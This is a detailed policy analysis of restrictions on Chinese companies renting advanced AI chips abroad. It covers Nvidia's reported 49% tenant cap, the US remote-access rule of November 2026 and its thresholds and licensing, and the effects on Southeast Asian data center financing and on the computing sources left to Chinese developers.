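"Chinese" also needs a definition. The US rule refers to an entity "headquartered in" China. *Nvidia: Closing a Loophole* (Andrew Stuttaford, National Review, 2026) quotes text that covers "direct or indirect access" to computing power. Nvidia's reported instruction has no known equivalent of either phrase.

Without a definition of which capacity counts as Chinese, operators could reasonably disagree about common arrangements. If a Japanese company leases 5,000 chips and passes them on to ByteDance, the operator's contract is with a Japanese customer, but a Chinese company uses the chips. A Chinese customer could also rent capacity to users elsewhere. Tencent's executives have said that the computing power it is acquiring will go first to training and running its own models, and that its cloud business might later rent some out. If a Brazilian retailer used part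 of Oracle's capacity through Tencent Cloud, it would be unclear whether Oracle should count that part as Chinese.

An operator could also easily satisfy a loose definition by moving contracts to subsidiaries registered outside China, like Alibaba's Apex in Singapore. To prevent that, Nvidia would have to trace each tenant's ownership, as US regulators do.

### What happens to the old leases?

The cap exempts existing leases, which delays its effect for years at some operators. If Oracle's five-year lease to Tencent counts as existing, Tencent can keep using the chips until about 2031. Megaspeed's main agreement with Apex was to run until March 2028. By the time leases like these end, their chips will be well behind the newest ones, so the exemption matters most in its first year or two.

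It is also hard to tell which leases predate the cap. According to Radar Digital's *Nvidia limits data center business with China to 49%* (2026), Nvidia's staff had been telling operators about the cap over the previous few months, so a lease signed in September might count as new for one operator and old for another that had not yet been told. Tencent and Oracle signed their lease in 2026, but neither has given the date.

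Renewals raise the same problem. If a tenant has an option to extend its lease for two years, the operator could argue that the extension is part of the old contract. It might argue the same about an amendment that adds chips. Megaspeed's records contain several amendments, so amending a lease is an ordinary way to expand a rental. Unless Nvidia treats the extra chips as new business, an operator could keep adding them to a lease that predates the cap.

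The exemption spares operators from breaking existing leases, which could lead to lawsuits and defaults on related loans. Because the cap affects only new business, it mainly changes what operators build next.

### Who would check?

Nvidia already inspects customers for another purpose, visiting their data centers and verifying their contracts, according to The Standard's *Nvidia halves Asia buyer list in China chip crackdown FT reports*. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia slashes list of authorized customers in Asia* adds that the company sent field inspectors and called customers to check whether they were genuine businesses or shell companies that forward chips to China.

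These checks are better suited to detecting smuggling than renting. An inspector who counts the servers in a hall can tell whether any are missing, but not who is logged in to them. The contracts name the tenants, but not necessarily the companies that the tenants resell to. To identify those companies, Nvidia would need information about the final users, which The Information reported it had begun to request, according to Radar Digital.

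A percentage is also harder to monitor than a ban. If Nvidia prohibited all Chinese tenants, finding one would prove a violation. To enforce a 49% cap, Nvidia needs to know every customer and how much each one rents, and the Chinese share changes whenever a lease starts or ends. An operator might comply when it orders its chips but exceed the limit six months later because a non-Chinese customer left, and Nvidia would then have to decide whether to penalize it.

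Nvidia may not have intended to enforce the cap that precisely. The Information, citing three sources, reported that Nvidia had not applied the guidance as a rigid rule. This and the Financial Times report could both be true, since sales staff can tell customers to sell 51% elsewhere and still make exceptions. The Information's report suggests that an operator at 60% might keep its supply if it could show it was looking for other tenants.

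### Why the cap could still bite

The cap can still hurt an operator that needs chips, because in a shortage Nvidia can fill its order last without announcing a penalty or proving a violation. An operator that has promised a tenant a cluster by March can't wait for a dispute over definitions to be settled. It may stay well below 49% to be safe, and the lack of a written rule could make it more cautious.

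Nvidia has also shown it will give up customers. Its "white list" cut the number of authorized buyers in Asia by more than half. The Next Web's *Nvidia builds a white list* argues that this put legitimate operators in an awkward position and sent business to suppliers that offered similar computing power with fewer checks, increasingly Chinese chipmakers. Operators still on the list had good reason to take a spoken instruction seriously.

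The ratio can also be severe where non-Chinese customers are scarce. Suppose a neocloud in Johor can find such customers for only 1,000 new chips. It can then rent at most 960 new chips to Chinese companies, even if ByteDance wants 10,000. The cap sets no fixed number of chips, but this operator can rent more to Chinese companies only if it finds more non-Chinese demand. The Singapore company that complained to the Financial Times said strict enforcement could force facilities to scale back, as the ratio would require an operator in this position to do.

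Such an operator could try to attract other customers by charging them less. Every chip it rents to a non-Chinese company lets it rent 0.96 of a chip to a Chinese one. If it made 50 cents an hour in profit on each Chinese rental, it could lose up to 48 cents an hour on each non-Chinese rental and still break even. If Nvidia applies the cap to revenue, the discount would work less well, because cheap rentals add little to the non-Chinese share.

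The cap probably slows the growth of offshore rental in Southeast Asia more than it reduces the amount Chinese companies already rent. The size of the slowdown depends on whether those companies can move to larger clouds and how strictly Nvidia treats the neoclouds they leave.

### What commentators made of it

Few commentators judged the cap on its own, because Huang's resignation and the US rule soon drew their attention. Six days after the Financial Times report, Downing concluded in his article on Nvidia's crackdown on rentals that China's two routes to Nvidia's computing power, renting abroad and buying chips that comply with US rules, were both "running short". Stan was more restrained and called the cap "another obstacle" for Chinese developers of AI models.

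Others wrote as if the route were still open. On November 16, Stuttaford called remote use a big loophole because Chinese companies could still use chips that nobody could ship to them. He welcomed the government's plan to restrict it as overdue and did not mention Nvidia's cap. TechSpot wrote in mid-November that a Chinese company could still rent a processor it could not legally buy. A month before the cap became public, Patrizio had explained that US restrictions mainly target shipments, so they are hard to apply to customers who rent computing power in another country.

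These judgments are compatible. Downing was writing about how much computing power Chinese companies could get, while Stuttaford and TechSpot were writing about what the law allowed, which Nvidia's instruction could not change. Downing's view is harder to test. Only 16 days passed between the Financial Times report and the US rule, and no one has published figures for the leases that operators signed or turned down in the months when Nvidia's staff were passing on the instruction.

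## What does the US rule of November 19, 2026 require?

The remote-access rule requires a license to supply advanced chips to a foreign data center if the supplier knows that the data center will give Chinese companies more than 12,000,000 TPP of computing power, about as much as 760 Nvidia H100 chips provide. The rule also requires a license for most shipments of advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries, whoever the tenants are.

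The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the rule as an interim final rule, which takes effect before the public has commented and can be revised afterwards. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the rule runs to 132 pages and that Commerce cited the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as its authority to skip prior notice. In its press release, BIS credited the National Security Council and the Treasury Department with both ordering the rule and writing it. Agencies rarely attribute their own regulations to others, and the credit is consistent with the public quarrel between Treasury and Commerce over who had delayed the rule.

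Two other parts of the rule matter less for renting. One makes it harder for foreign chip factories to treat an advanced chip as uncontrolled when its designer is in a country that cannot freely buy AI chips. The other formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS had announced 18 months earlier that it would not enforce.

### When a supplier needs a license

The main requirement is in section 744.24, a new section of the Export Administration Regulations, and applies when somebody exports, reexports or transfers a covered item. According to Morrison Foerster, the covered items are advanced AI chips, computers that contain them, and related products that regulators list elsewhere, for example because they encrypt data. Associated software and technology are covered too, but high-bandwidth memory sold by itself is not. The rule applies regardless of who makes the chip, so an operator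 can't avoid it by buying from AMD, as it might avoid Nvidia's cap.

The rule also depends on who will use the data center. It covers companies with a head office or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, even if the data center is in Japan or Norway. Johnson counts more than 20 embargoed countries but mistakenly places the data centers, rather than the tenants' headquarters, in them.

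This definition settles two questions that Nvidia's cap left open. Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary Apex counts as Chinese because of its parent. The rule also covers "direct or indirect access", so going through a non-Chinese intermediary doesn't avoid it. If Tencent uses Datasection's chips through a third party, as the Financial Times reported, Datasection is still giving a Chinese company access to them.

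Finally, the supplier must have "knowledge" of this use at the time of the transaction. In US export law, knowledge includes being aware that the use is highly probable, and the government can infer this awareness when a company deliberately avoids finding out. For example, a server maker that sells 10,000 chips to a new neocloud whose only known customer is Alibaba can't protect itself by not asking what the chips are for. But a supplier that checked carefully and found no Chinese tenant has not broken the rule if the operator signs one a year later.

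The Bureau of Industry and Security expects suppliers and data centers to perform "robust due diligence", which includes looking for direct or indirect Chinese ownership or control. This check is broader than the license test. For example, if a Singapore company has a large Chinese minority shareholder, its supplier has to investigate that shareholder even if the company has no Chinese parent. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) adds that data centers serving companies from the embargoed countries must identify their end users.

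### Chips that are already abroad

The rule also applies when an operator changes what it does with chips it already has. Suppose a neocloud in Osaka rents 5,000 B300s to a Japanese carmaker. The carmaker leaves in 2027, and Alibaba wants to take over the lease. The chips stay in Osaka, but US export regulations treat a change in an item's use within a foreign country as a transfer, so the neocloud needs a license before it rents them to Alibaba. According to Morrison Foerster, this holds even if the company that now has the chips took no part in the original sale, so a neocloud that bought its servers second-hand would need a license too.

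Operators also can't rely on the usual exemption from US export rules for foreign-made products in which controlled American parts make up only a small share of the value. A Japanese company might build a few Nvidia servers into a prefabricated data center with generators and cooling, then argue that the chips are a minor part of the price. Section 744.24 rules out that argument when anyone in the supply chain knows of the prohibited use. Morrison Foerster calls this a "see-through" provision because regulators look through the finished product to the chips inside it.

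BIS also keeps its authority, under the foreign direct product rule, over chips made abroad with American technology. When BIS rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule, it kept the part that had extended this authority to advanced chips going anywhere in the world.

### How many chips is 12,000,000 TPP?

An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so a data center can let Chinese companies use up to 757 of them without exceeding the threshold. The limit is the same for the H200, which has more memory but the same processing speed. The law firm Pillsbury notes that AMD's MI325X has a TPP below 21,000, so at least 571 of those chips would stay within the threshold.

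The threshold for the B300 is harder to calculate because the chip's TPP depends on which of its speeds regulators use. Megaspeed's contracts imply that a chip of this generation performs about 2,500 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives a TPP of 40,000 and a threshold of 300 chips. But the definition of TPP uses the bit length that gives the highest score, and Nvidia designed these chips to be especially fast with 4-bit numbers. At the roughly 15,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second that Nvidia advertises, the TPP would be 60,000 and the threshold 200 chips. The calculations below use 300, the figure more favorable to the tenant.

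At October's international price, 300 B300s cost about $22.5 million. The deals described earlier are much larger. Tencent's lease from Oracle, for example, covers about 100,000 chips.

A university laboratory or a small startup could still do a lot with a cluster of this size, but a company competing with the leading American developers could not train its main models on it. If Nvidia's projection of 20 hours for a 395-billion-parameter model assumed 8,000 H100s, the same training would take about nine days on 757. In a year, they could supply 6.6 million H100-hours, or roughly 2% of the computing that ChinaTalk's Nick Corvino estimated all Chinese developers use for training.

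### The rule and the cap in the same data center

If a data center in Japan has 10,000 B300s, the US rule lets its operator rent about 300 of them, or 3%, to Chinese companies without a license. Nvidia's cap lets the operator rent them 4,900, if the cap counts chips.

| B300s in the data center | Chips Chinese tenants may use under the 49% cap | Chips they may use under the US rule without a license |
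|---|---|---|
| 500 | 245 | 300 |
| 10,000 | 4,900 | 300 |
| 100,000 | 49,000 | 300 |

Nvidia's 49% cap allows more chips in a larger data center, while the rule's threshold stays fixed. Below about 610 chips, the cap is stricter. For example, an operator with 300 B300s could rent all of them to Alibaba without needing a license under section 744.24, but would break Nvidia's instruction. Above that size, the rule is stricter, and the gap between the two limits becomes very large as the data center grows.

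If a data center gives Chinese companies the use of more than 300 chips, the license requirement covers advanced chips destined for that site, including those for other customers. Read literally, the rule requires a supplier that knows Alibaba rents 1,000 of the 10,000 B300s to get a license before delivering another 2,000 for a Japanese bank. One large Chinese tenant can therefore delay the expansion of the whole site.

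The threshold also applies to "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. If an operator has two such sites in Osaka and Tokyo, and Alibaba rents 200 B300s at each, the total is 400, so the operator needs a license. Without this provision, an operator could avoid the license requirement by dividing a large cluster into small ones on paper.

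General cloud companies may find this part especially difficult, since they routinely link their data centers so customers can move work among them. Having many other customers helps them meet Nvidia's cap but not the US rule, and a cloud company with linked sites in several countries might have only one allowance of 12,000,000 TPP for all those sites. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the computing they provide to Chinese customers from the rest.

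### When the rule applies

The rule took effect on November 19, 2026, when the government published it in the Federal Register. Companies that ship chips after that date must first get any license the rule requires, although a 30-day clause protects some shipments already on their way. Anyone can comment on the rule until January 19, 2027.

Operators that were already giving Chinese companies more than the threshold amount have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, before they need a license to continue. They must have the license by then, so an operator that applies in January needs BIS to decide quickly. The 90 days cover existing services and give no general permission to expand. If such an operator orders more B300s in December, its supplier needs a license for them immediately.

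Several news reports confused these dates. Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026) reported that the whole rule takes effect in 90 days. Johnson wrote that the 90 days applied to companies with pending or ongoing chip sales, which could have misled a supplier into shipping without a license. ABC News reported on November 16 that the rule had taken effect immediately, but it took effect three days later.

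### A license for five countries

The rule also requires a license to export advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries, because BIS sees a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion" there. This requirement is aimed mainly at smuggling. It applies regardless of the number of chips or who the tenants are, so a Malaysian company that wants 100 B300s to serve Malaysian hospitals needs a license too.

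Companies with their head office or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt from the five-country license requirement, provided that whoever supplies the chips reports the transaction to BIS. Microsoft can therefore equip a data center in Johor without a license, while a Malaysian competitor has to apply for one. American companies are still subject to section 744.24, which applies if they rent more than the threshold amount to Tencent.

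The two requirements, together with the 2023 rule on Chinese companies' own purchases, give the following results for a new shipment of 1,000 B300s:

| Who receives the chips, and for whom | License needed? |
|---|---|
| Malaysian operator in Johor, with only Malaysian tenants | Yes, because of the country |
| American company in Johor, with no Chinese tenants | No, but the supplier must report the shipment |
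| American company in Johor, to rent all of them to Tencent | Yes, because of the use |
| Japanese operator in Osaka, with only Japanese tenants | No |
| Japanese operator in Osaka, to rent all of them to Tencent | Yes, because of the use |
| Alibaba's own subsidiary in Osaka | Yes, because of its parent, as since 2023 |

The rule also restores the earlier license requirements for other groups of countries, including the Gulf states. The legal basis for those requirements had become doubtful after BIS stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule.

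The Commerce Secretary can add countries to the list of five after consulting either the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. If neoclouds moved from Johor to the Philippines, for example, Washington could extend the license requirement to that country without writing a new rule. BIS also threatens governments that tolerate evasion with consequences that could include restrictions on their exports to the United States.

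### The exception for recommendations

Section 744.24 exempts "commercial recommender systems", the software that chooses which products an online shop displays or which video a social media user sees next. The Bureau of Industry and Security reasons that these systems don't pose the same threat to national security as models that could help design weapons or carry out cyberattacks.

The exception could matter a great deal to the largest tenants, because ByteDance's TikTok and Alibaba's shopping sites depend on recommendations. If ByteDance rented 5,000 B300s in Japan only to rank TikTok videos, the operator could apparently supply them without a license, even though 5,000 is far above the threshold.

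However, the same chips can also train a chatbot. An operator that relies on the exception needs to know what its tenant is running, but a tenant that leases a whole cluster often installs its own software and keeps the operator out. A contract could forbid other uses, but the operator would have trouble noticing a violation. If ByteDance used 4,800 of the 5,000 chips for recommendations and 200 for its Doubao chatbot, the operator would also need to know whether BIS counts 200 chips toward the threshold or all 5,000. Morrison Foerster also points out that the exception matters for the 90-day deadline, since an operator whose tenant runs only recommendations may not need to apply.

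BIS's exception applies to the control on renting but doesn't remove the five-country requirement, so a Malaysian operator that wants new chips for TikTok's recommendations still needs a license to import them.

### How BIS will judge applications

BIS will review applications under section 744.24 case by case, whereas it applies a presumption of denial when a Chinese company tries to buy a B300 for its own data center abroad. A supplier therefore has a better chance of getting a license to sell 5,000 B300s to a Japanese neocloud that will rent them to Alibaba than to sell them to Alibaba's subsidiary in Osaka.

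This difference has some logic. A Japanese operator can refuse suspicious work, report it to BIS and cut the tenant off, whereas Alibaba can't be expected to police itself for the US government. Case-by-case review also lets BIS approve a harmless project without changing the rule. But applicants have little assurance of approval, because BIS wrote the rule to "undermine" Chinese companies' remote access to large numbers of advanced chips, and rejecting every large lease would be consistent with that purpose.

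The standard is also hard for a bank to rely on. Before November, a bank lending to a neocloud could estimate the neocloud's income from its lease. Now the bank has to guess how officials will judge the tenant, with no past decisions to go by. The agency's overview of the rule describes case-by-case review for the control on renting but gives no standard for shipments to the five countries.

### Is remote access now an export?

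BIS used an end-use control, an old technique that makes the need for a license depend on what the buyer will do with an item. For example, a pump that can go to a dairy without a license may need one if the seller knows it is going to a chemical weapons plant. Section 744.24 likewise treats large-scale computing for Chinese companies as a restricted use. Whoever supplies the chip or changes its use needs the license. BIS did not declare that logging in to a computer is an export.

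The rule leaves intact part of BIS's older position, set out in opinions from 2009 and 2014, that remote access generally involves no export. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* concludes that the rule "materially narrows" that position but does not, on its face, entirely overturn it. An operator that rents 100 H100s to a Chinese company can still rely on the old reasoning. So can a company that lets foreign customers run ordinary business software on its server without downloading it, since the rule concerns advanced chips.

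In practice, the provision on changes of use brings BIS close to regulating the rental itself. If the Osaka neocloud replaces its carmaker customer with Alibaba, it needs a license because of the new lease, even though only data crosses a border. A lawyer could object that this stretches the meaning of "transfer". BIS would answer that its regulations already covered changes of use and that it has only added one more use to the restricted list.

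The technique works less well against leases that were already running on November 19. An operator that installed its chips in 2025 and still rents them to the same Chinese company isn't shipping anything or changing the chips' use. This may explain why BIS threatens operators that miss the 90-day deadline with "future export restrictions". BIS can refuse them new chips without proving that an old lease involved a transfer. An operator that plans to grow can't ignore that threat, but one that intends to run its present chips until they wear out has less to fear, unless BIS also blacklists it and cuts off its spare parts. The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS act against both kinds of operator by requiring a license for remote access to the chips.

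The rule also does not control what the tenant downloads. BIS removed the AI Diffusion Rule's control on model weights when it rescinded that rule, so a Chinese company that trains a model on legally rented chips can download it without a license for the weights themselves.

### What remains unlicensed or unclear

A Chinese company can stay below the threshold at many data centers at once, because the license test does not add up the chips one tenant rents from unconnected operators in, say, Japan, Norway and Canada. But training a large model requires closely connected chips, and connecting the sites could make them linked data centers. Small separate clusters are better suited to serving users, because each can answer its own share of the requests. Even so, replacing the roughly one million H100-equivalents that ChinaTalk estimates Chinese companies rent would take about 1,350 separate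 data centers, each just under the limit.

Data centers in the United States also appear to fall outside the new license requirement. BIS writes that the control applies to data centers "wherever located", but also that it concerns "overseas data centers". The rule requires a license only for an export, a reexport or a transfer within a foreign country, and delivering a server to Virginia is none of these. On that reading, a Chinese company could rent 10,000 chips in Virginia without anyone needing a license under section 744.24, although the rule would restrict the same lease in Osaka.

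Morrison Foerster advises companies to comment on both the threshold and the way BIS adds up computing power. It is unclear, for example, whether several tenants share a single allowance. BIS refers in one place to computing power for "an entity" and in another to "companies". If Alibaba and Tencent each rent 200 B300s in one data center, the operator exceeds the limit under the "companies" wording but arguably not under the "entity" wording. Morrison Foerster describes an "aggregate" threshold for access at a data center, which supports adding the tenants together, and a cautious operator would do so.

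Another problem is that TPP measures how fast chips can work but not how long a tenant uses them. A company that rents 600 B300s for one afternoon has access to twice the threshold, while one that rents 290 for five years stays under it and gets far more computing. This makes little difference to a neocloud with one long lease. But a general cloud company whose Chinese customers rent by the hour would have to monitor their combined use constantly, or set limits low enough that together they could never exceed the threshold.

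## What has happened since, and which routes remain?

In the two weeks after the remote-access rule took effect on November 19, the companies that sell and finance AI chips restricted offshore rental more tightly than the rule did. On November 26, CNBC reported that companies selling Nvidia chips had told neoclouds they would not supply them if any of the capacity went to Chinese tenants. According to Stan, CNBC relied on two people familiar with the matter. Nobody has reported how many sellers took this position.

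This is stricter than both Nvidia's cap and the rule, which lets a data center rent about 300 B300s to Chinese tenants without a license.

The sellers have good reason to be cautious, because the rule makes them responsible for getting a license. To use the rule's allowance, a seller would have to trace every tenant's parent company and add up the chips Chinese tenants use across linked data centers. That work would protect at most about $22.5 million of business, the price of 300 B300s. Pleading ignorance is also risky, because the rule presumes that the exporter knows of a forbidden use if a foreign data center can't or won't disclose who owns it, according to *US Chip Curbs Freeze Billions in Asian Data Centre Loans* (Faisal, 2026).

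The refusal covers only new chips, so an operator can keep its Chinese tenants on the machines it already has, at least until the February deadline. It may have to give up those tenants to get more chips.

### Nvidia stops shipments to four countries

Nvidia also told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, according to a Financial Times report summarized in The Straits Times' *Nvidia halts server shipments to four South-east Asian countries, including Singapore* (2026). Dell and Supermicro, which build servers around Nvidia's chips, told buyers there that Nvidia would not let their orders ship. The report's three sources did not know whether the halt was temporary.

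All four countries are on the rule's list of places where most shipments now need a license, so Nvidia may have halted shipments only to work out the paperwork. But Radar Digital's *Nvidia suspends server shipments to 4 countries, FT says* (2026) points out that the halt does not include Brazil, the fifth country on the list. Nanos and colleagues take the halt as a sign that Nvidia knows how risky shipments to Southeast Asia are. The halt also affects operators that have no Chinese tenants.

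Operators also had trouble with the paperwork. "No one knows how to apply for this license," a cloud company executive told the Financial Times after the 90-day period had begun.

Nvidia now requires neoclouds to list their customers and the capacity each one needs before it allocates chips, according to a report by The Information that Faisal (2026) describes in *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs*. Nvidia can also take chips back if the data center they were meant for falls behind schedule. The lists would help Nvidia enforce its 49% cap.

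### Resold chips and falling rents

According to Stan, sellers have offered thousands of B300s for resale since November 19. Many were meant for data centers serving Chinese companies, and some had never been switched on. A thousand B300s would cost about $75 million at October's international price. A Malaysian operator needs a license to sell its chips to another Malaysian company, unless the buyer has an American parent. It would not need one to sell them to a Japanese operator with no Chinese tenants.

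Rental prices for the B300 fell about 7% in a month, a small drop for a market that may be losing some of its largest customers. Nvidia had told investors in mid-November that rents were more than 60% above their level at the chip's launch, so a 7% fall from there would leave them almost 50% above it.

Strong demand elsewhere may have limited the fall in rents, but most Chinese tenants had probably not left yet, because the rule gives their operators until February 17. Rents could fall much further if many leases end around that date.

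Asian data center operators are meanwhile looking for American customers. The rule's control on renting to Chinese companies would not apply to an American tenant. Having one would not help a Malaysian operator import more chips, though, because the license requirement for imports depends on who receives the chips, not who rents them.

### Is the figure of $12.58 billion right?

The research firm SemiAnalysis is tracking $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies have delayed or cancelled since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI. No other organization has published a matching total, but reporters have named enough troubled loans to roughly check the figure.

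Bloomberg identified four loans, worth $7.8 billion in total, that faced delays, extra reviews or missing lenders, Faisal writes. Three, for Bridge Data Centres, Digital Halo and Aolani, total $7.45 billion. The fourth is probably a $300 million loan for a Thai data center that a private credit fund has abandoned, according to CFi.CN's *美AI芯片新规重挫亚洲数据中心融资* (2026) ("New US AI chip rule hits Asian data center financing"). Reuters found two more, which appear in AsiaOne's *New US chip curbs prompt tighter bank scrutiny* (2026).

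| Borrower | Size of loan | Known Chinese customers | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge Data Centres, for Malaysia | $6.6 billion | ByteDance | Some lenders are waiting for further checks |
| Zankore, for Indonesia | Up to $3.1 billion | None named | Zankore has drawn no money, and lenders have stopped bringing in other banks |
| PaleBlueDot, for South Korea | About $600 million | Xiaohongshu, a social media company | Lenders are asking whether the site needs a license |
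| Aolani | $480 million | ByteDance | Five lenders have discussed pulling out |
| Digital Halo, for Malaysia | $372 million | Alibaba | One bank has decided not to take part |
| Thai data center | $300 million | None named | One fund has withdrawn |

The six loans total about $11.5 billion, close to SemiAnalysis's figure. The match may be a coincidence, because the size of a loan can differ from the value of the cloud business it funds. A bank might lend $400 million for a cluster that brings in $600 million over its lease. It is also unclear how much of Bridge's loan, which makes up more than half of the total, depends on Chinese tenants.

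The figure is therefore a believable measure of delayed business, but there is little public evidence of cancellations. As of November 25, Bloomberg had not reported any. Aolani's deal seems closest to collapse, since Radar Digital reports that ByteDance might abandon it as well.

If the whole $12.58 billion were leases at the $80,000 per chip that Tencent reportedly pays Datasection, it would cover about 157,000 Blackwell chips. These are equivalent to roughly 390,000 H100s, or almost 40% of what ChinaTalk estimates Chinese companies rent abroad. Most would be chips that tenants were still expecting, so losing them would slow growth in rentals more than it would reduce the current total.

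### How banks are protecting themselves

American banks had begun to worry before the rule came out. Dina (2026) reports in *US banks add chip-curbs clause to Bain data centre loan* that Citigroup and JPMorgan Chase added terms to Bridge's proposed loan that make the company responsible for following US chip rules and let the banks declare a default if it breaks them. Bridge had once sold capacity to Megaspeed, the neocloud that rented chips to Alibaba. The two banks reportedly made the change before news of Jensen Huang's affair. About a dozen bankers at Asian and European lenders said their firms had not changed their terms.

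Lenders may now refuse to release money for chips until the borrower shows them a US license, Manoj Purush of the law firm Reed Smith told Reuters. By then, a neocloud may already have reserved electricity and started construction, and it would still have to pay for both if it lost its main tenant. According to AsiaOne, lenders may prefer to cancel an undrawn loan if the borrower can't get a license.

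Faisal writes that Singapore bankers expect lending for AI chips in Southeast Asia to slow for six to twelve months. The ratings agency S&P thinks lenders would stay cautious even if Washington reversed the rule now, because they have seen how far US policy can reach.

They are not abandoning the industry, though. Data center companies in the Asia-Pacific region borrowed $36.9 billion between January and December 2, 45% more than in 2025. Most of that borrowing came before the rule, so the figure shows how large the boom was but is weak evidence of whether it will continue.

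### Malaysia, Thailand and Singapore

Malaysia has the most to lose. Bridge and Digital Halo account for about $7 billion of the loans in the table, and Aolani had planned a roughly sevenfold expansion in Malaysia. DayOne, ByteDance's largest data center supplier, has paused its plans to list shares in the United States, according to CFi.CN.

The danger may be larger than figures from the French bank Natixis seem to suggest. Natixis counts $48 billion in syndicated loans for Southeast Asian data centers since 2023, of which $3.6 billion went to projects with Chinese owners and tenants. But DayOne's Johor loans alone are worth about $7.3 billion, so Natixis must be using a narrow definition. Many more loans depend on Chinese tenants in data centers with non-Chinese owners.

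Thailand has a pipeline of data center projects worth 750 billion baht, or more than $20 billion. According to Thailand Business News' *US AI Chip Curbs Put Thailand’s 750-Billion-Baht Data Centre Pipeline* (2026), the country's direct exposure is limited, and the main risk comes from the restrictions on serving Chinese companies. The $300 million loan is the only Thai deal known to be in trouble, and it equals little more than 1% of the pipeline.

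Singapore has few large AI data centers, so its exposure is mostly financial. The city's major banks are reviewing their data center clients. DBS, which arranged Aolani's loan, was trying to transfer to investors the risk on about $1 billion of lending when the news slowed the deal. Nvidia also books many of its sales in Singapore. Its subsidiary there took in $104 billion in 2025, up 72% in a year, but that figure includes sales to Taiwan and China, so it is a poor measure of what the region might lose.

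As far as is known, the host governments have responded more to suspect companies than to the rule itself. Malaysia decided to alert its data centers to companies on the US blacklist, and police in Singapore and Malaysia are investigating some of Nvidia's partners. These governments have reason to cooperate, because BIS will decide whether their operators get licenses and has threatened countries that tolerate evasion. The Thai government is not known to have responded publicly.

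### China threatens countermeasures

Beijing reacted more sharply to the rule than it had to Nvidia's cap. On November 17, the day after BIS released the rule, China's Commerce Ministry warned of countermeasures if the United States acted unilaterally. Foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said China would "do what is necessary" to protect its rights. Neither gave details, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026). Stan still described the countermeasures as a threat nine days later, and no specific measure is known to have followed.

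China could do real damage if it retaliated. In 2025 it responded to American tariffs by restricting exports of rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and many electronic parts. But the rule also helps Beijing by making foreign chips harder to rely on, which supports the government's campaign to get companies to buy Chinese ones.

### What Chinese companies can still use

Chinese companies still have several ways to get computing power. The table gives the approximate scale of each in H100-equivalents.

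| Source | Possible scale | Legal under US rules? | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leases that were running on November 19 | About 1 million until February 17, 2027 | Mostly yes | The price in the contract |
| New rentals with a license | No fixed limit, but no known approvals | Yes | Market rent, plus delays |
| Rentals below the threshold | Up to 757 per data center | Yes | Market rent |
| Data centers in the United States | Limited by free capacity | Apparently yes | Market rent |
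| H200s imported into China | About 40,000 in the mainland so far | Yes, with a license | About $30,000 per chip, including the server |
| Chinese-made chips | About 250,000 a year | BIS objects to some | Varies by maker |
| Smuggled chips | Perhaps 550,000 in 2026 | No | About $350,000 per B300 |

The existing leases are by far the largest source, but they can shrink quickly after February if operators don't get licenses. A neocloud that wins BIS's approval for a new cluster could still be unable to buy it if the companies that supply Nvidia chips refuse to serve anyone with Chinese tenants.

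Rentals below the threshold face the same problem, because the sellers CNBC described would not supply chips for those either. A Chinese startup would have to find an operator that already has spare chips. This should be possible for now, because operators in Asia are looking for tenants.

Chinese companies may also legally build data centers in the United States and use them from abroad, according to Nanos and colleagues. The 2023 requirement for Chinese-owned buyers covers chips sent to any other country but not chips that stay in the United States, and the new rule appears not to cover American sites either. A company that invested there would risk Washington closing this gap, since it would be strange to drive ByteDance out of Malaysia but let it rent the same chips in Virginia. American capacity is also scarce, and a US landlord may not want the attention that such a tenant would bring.

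### Permitted and Chinese-made chips

Beijing could replace part of the lost computing power by letting in more H200s. AsiaOne reported earlier that about 600,000 were waiting in Hong Kong for Beijing's approval. Those chips would replace almost 60% of the computing power that ChinaTalk estimates Chinese companies rent.

The figure of 600,000 chips is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. Nvidia reported $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China for its latest quarter, which is about 80,000 chips at the $30,000 that Megaspeed paid per chip, including the server. Earlier licensed sales were very small. The 600,000 may include chips that customers had ordered but not paid for. Since Nvidia has stopped shipping these products to China, Beijing can probably release far fewer than 600,000.

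China's own chips are the only source that Washington can't cut off by refusing a license. In May 2025 BIS warned that using some of Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere in the world could violate US rules, but it has little power to enforce those rules inside China.

Production is the difficulty. Huawei, the leading Chinese designer, relies on the manufacturer SMIC, which produces few working chips from each silicon wafer, according to SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*. Large chips suffer most from this. If defects fall randomly on a wafer, the share of chips without any is

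share of good chips = e^(−defects per cm² × chip area in cm²)

SMIC used most of its advanced capacity for phone chips because they made better business sense than large AI chips. If a wafer has 0.2 defects per square centimeter, for example, about 82% of chips work when each is 1 square centimeter, roughly the size of a phone processor, but only 30% work when each is 6 square centimeters, like a large AI chip. The wafer also holds six times as many of the small chips, so it yields about 16 times as many working phone processors as large AI chips.

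SemiAnalysis warned that this could change quickly, and a shortage of rented chips would give SMIC's customers a reason to pay more for AI chips. But replacing the rented chips would take about four years at China's 2026 output, and developers rarely use domestic chips for their main training runs.

### Smuggling

Smugglers can offer chips that Washington would never license, but they charge nearly five times the world price. In 2026 US prosecutors brought a case against Supermicro executives over about $2.5 billion worth of servers. That sum would buy 50,000 chips if the servers cost $400,000 each, like the expensive ones in China's trade statistics, or 82,000 if they cost $244,000 each, like Megaspeed's H100 servers. A scheme of that size would rival the largest known leases, though not all of the servers necessarily reached China.

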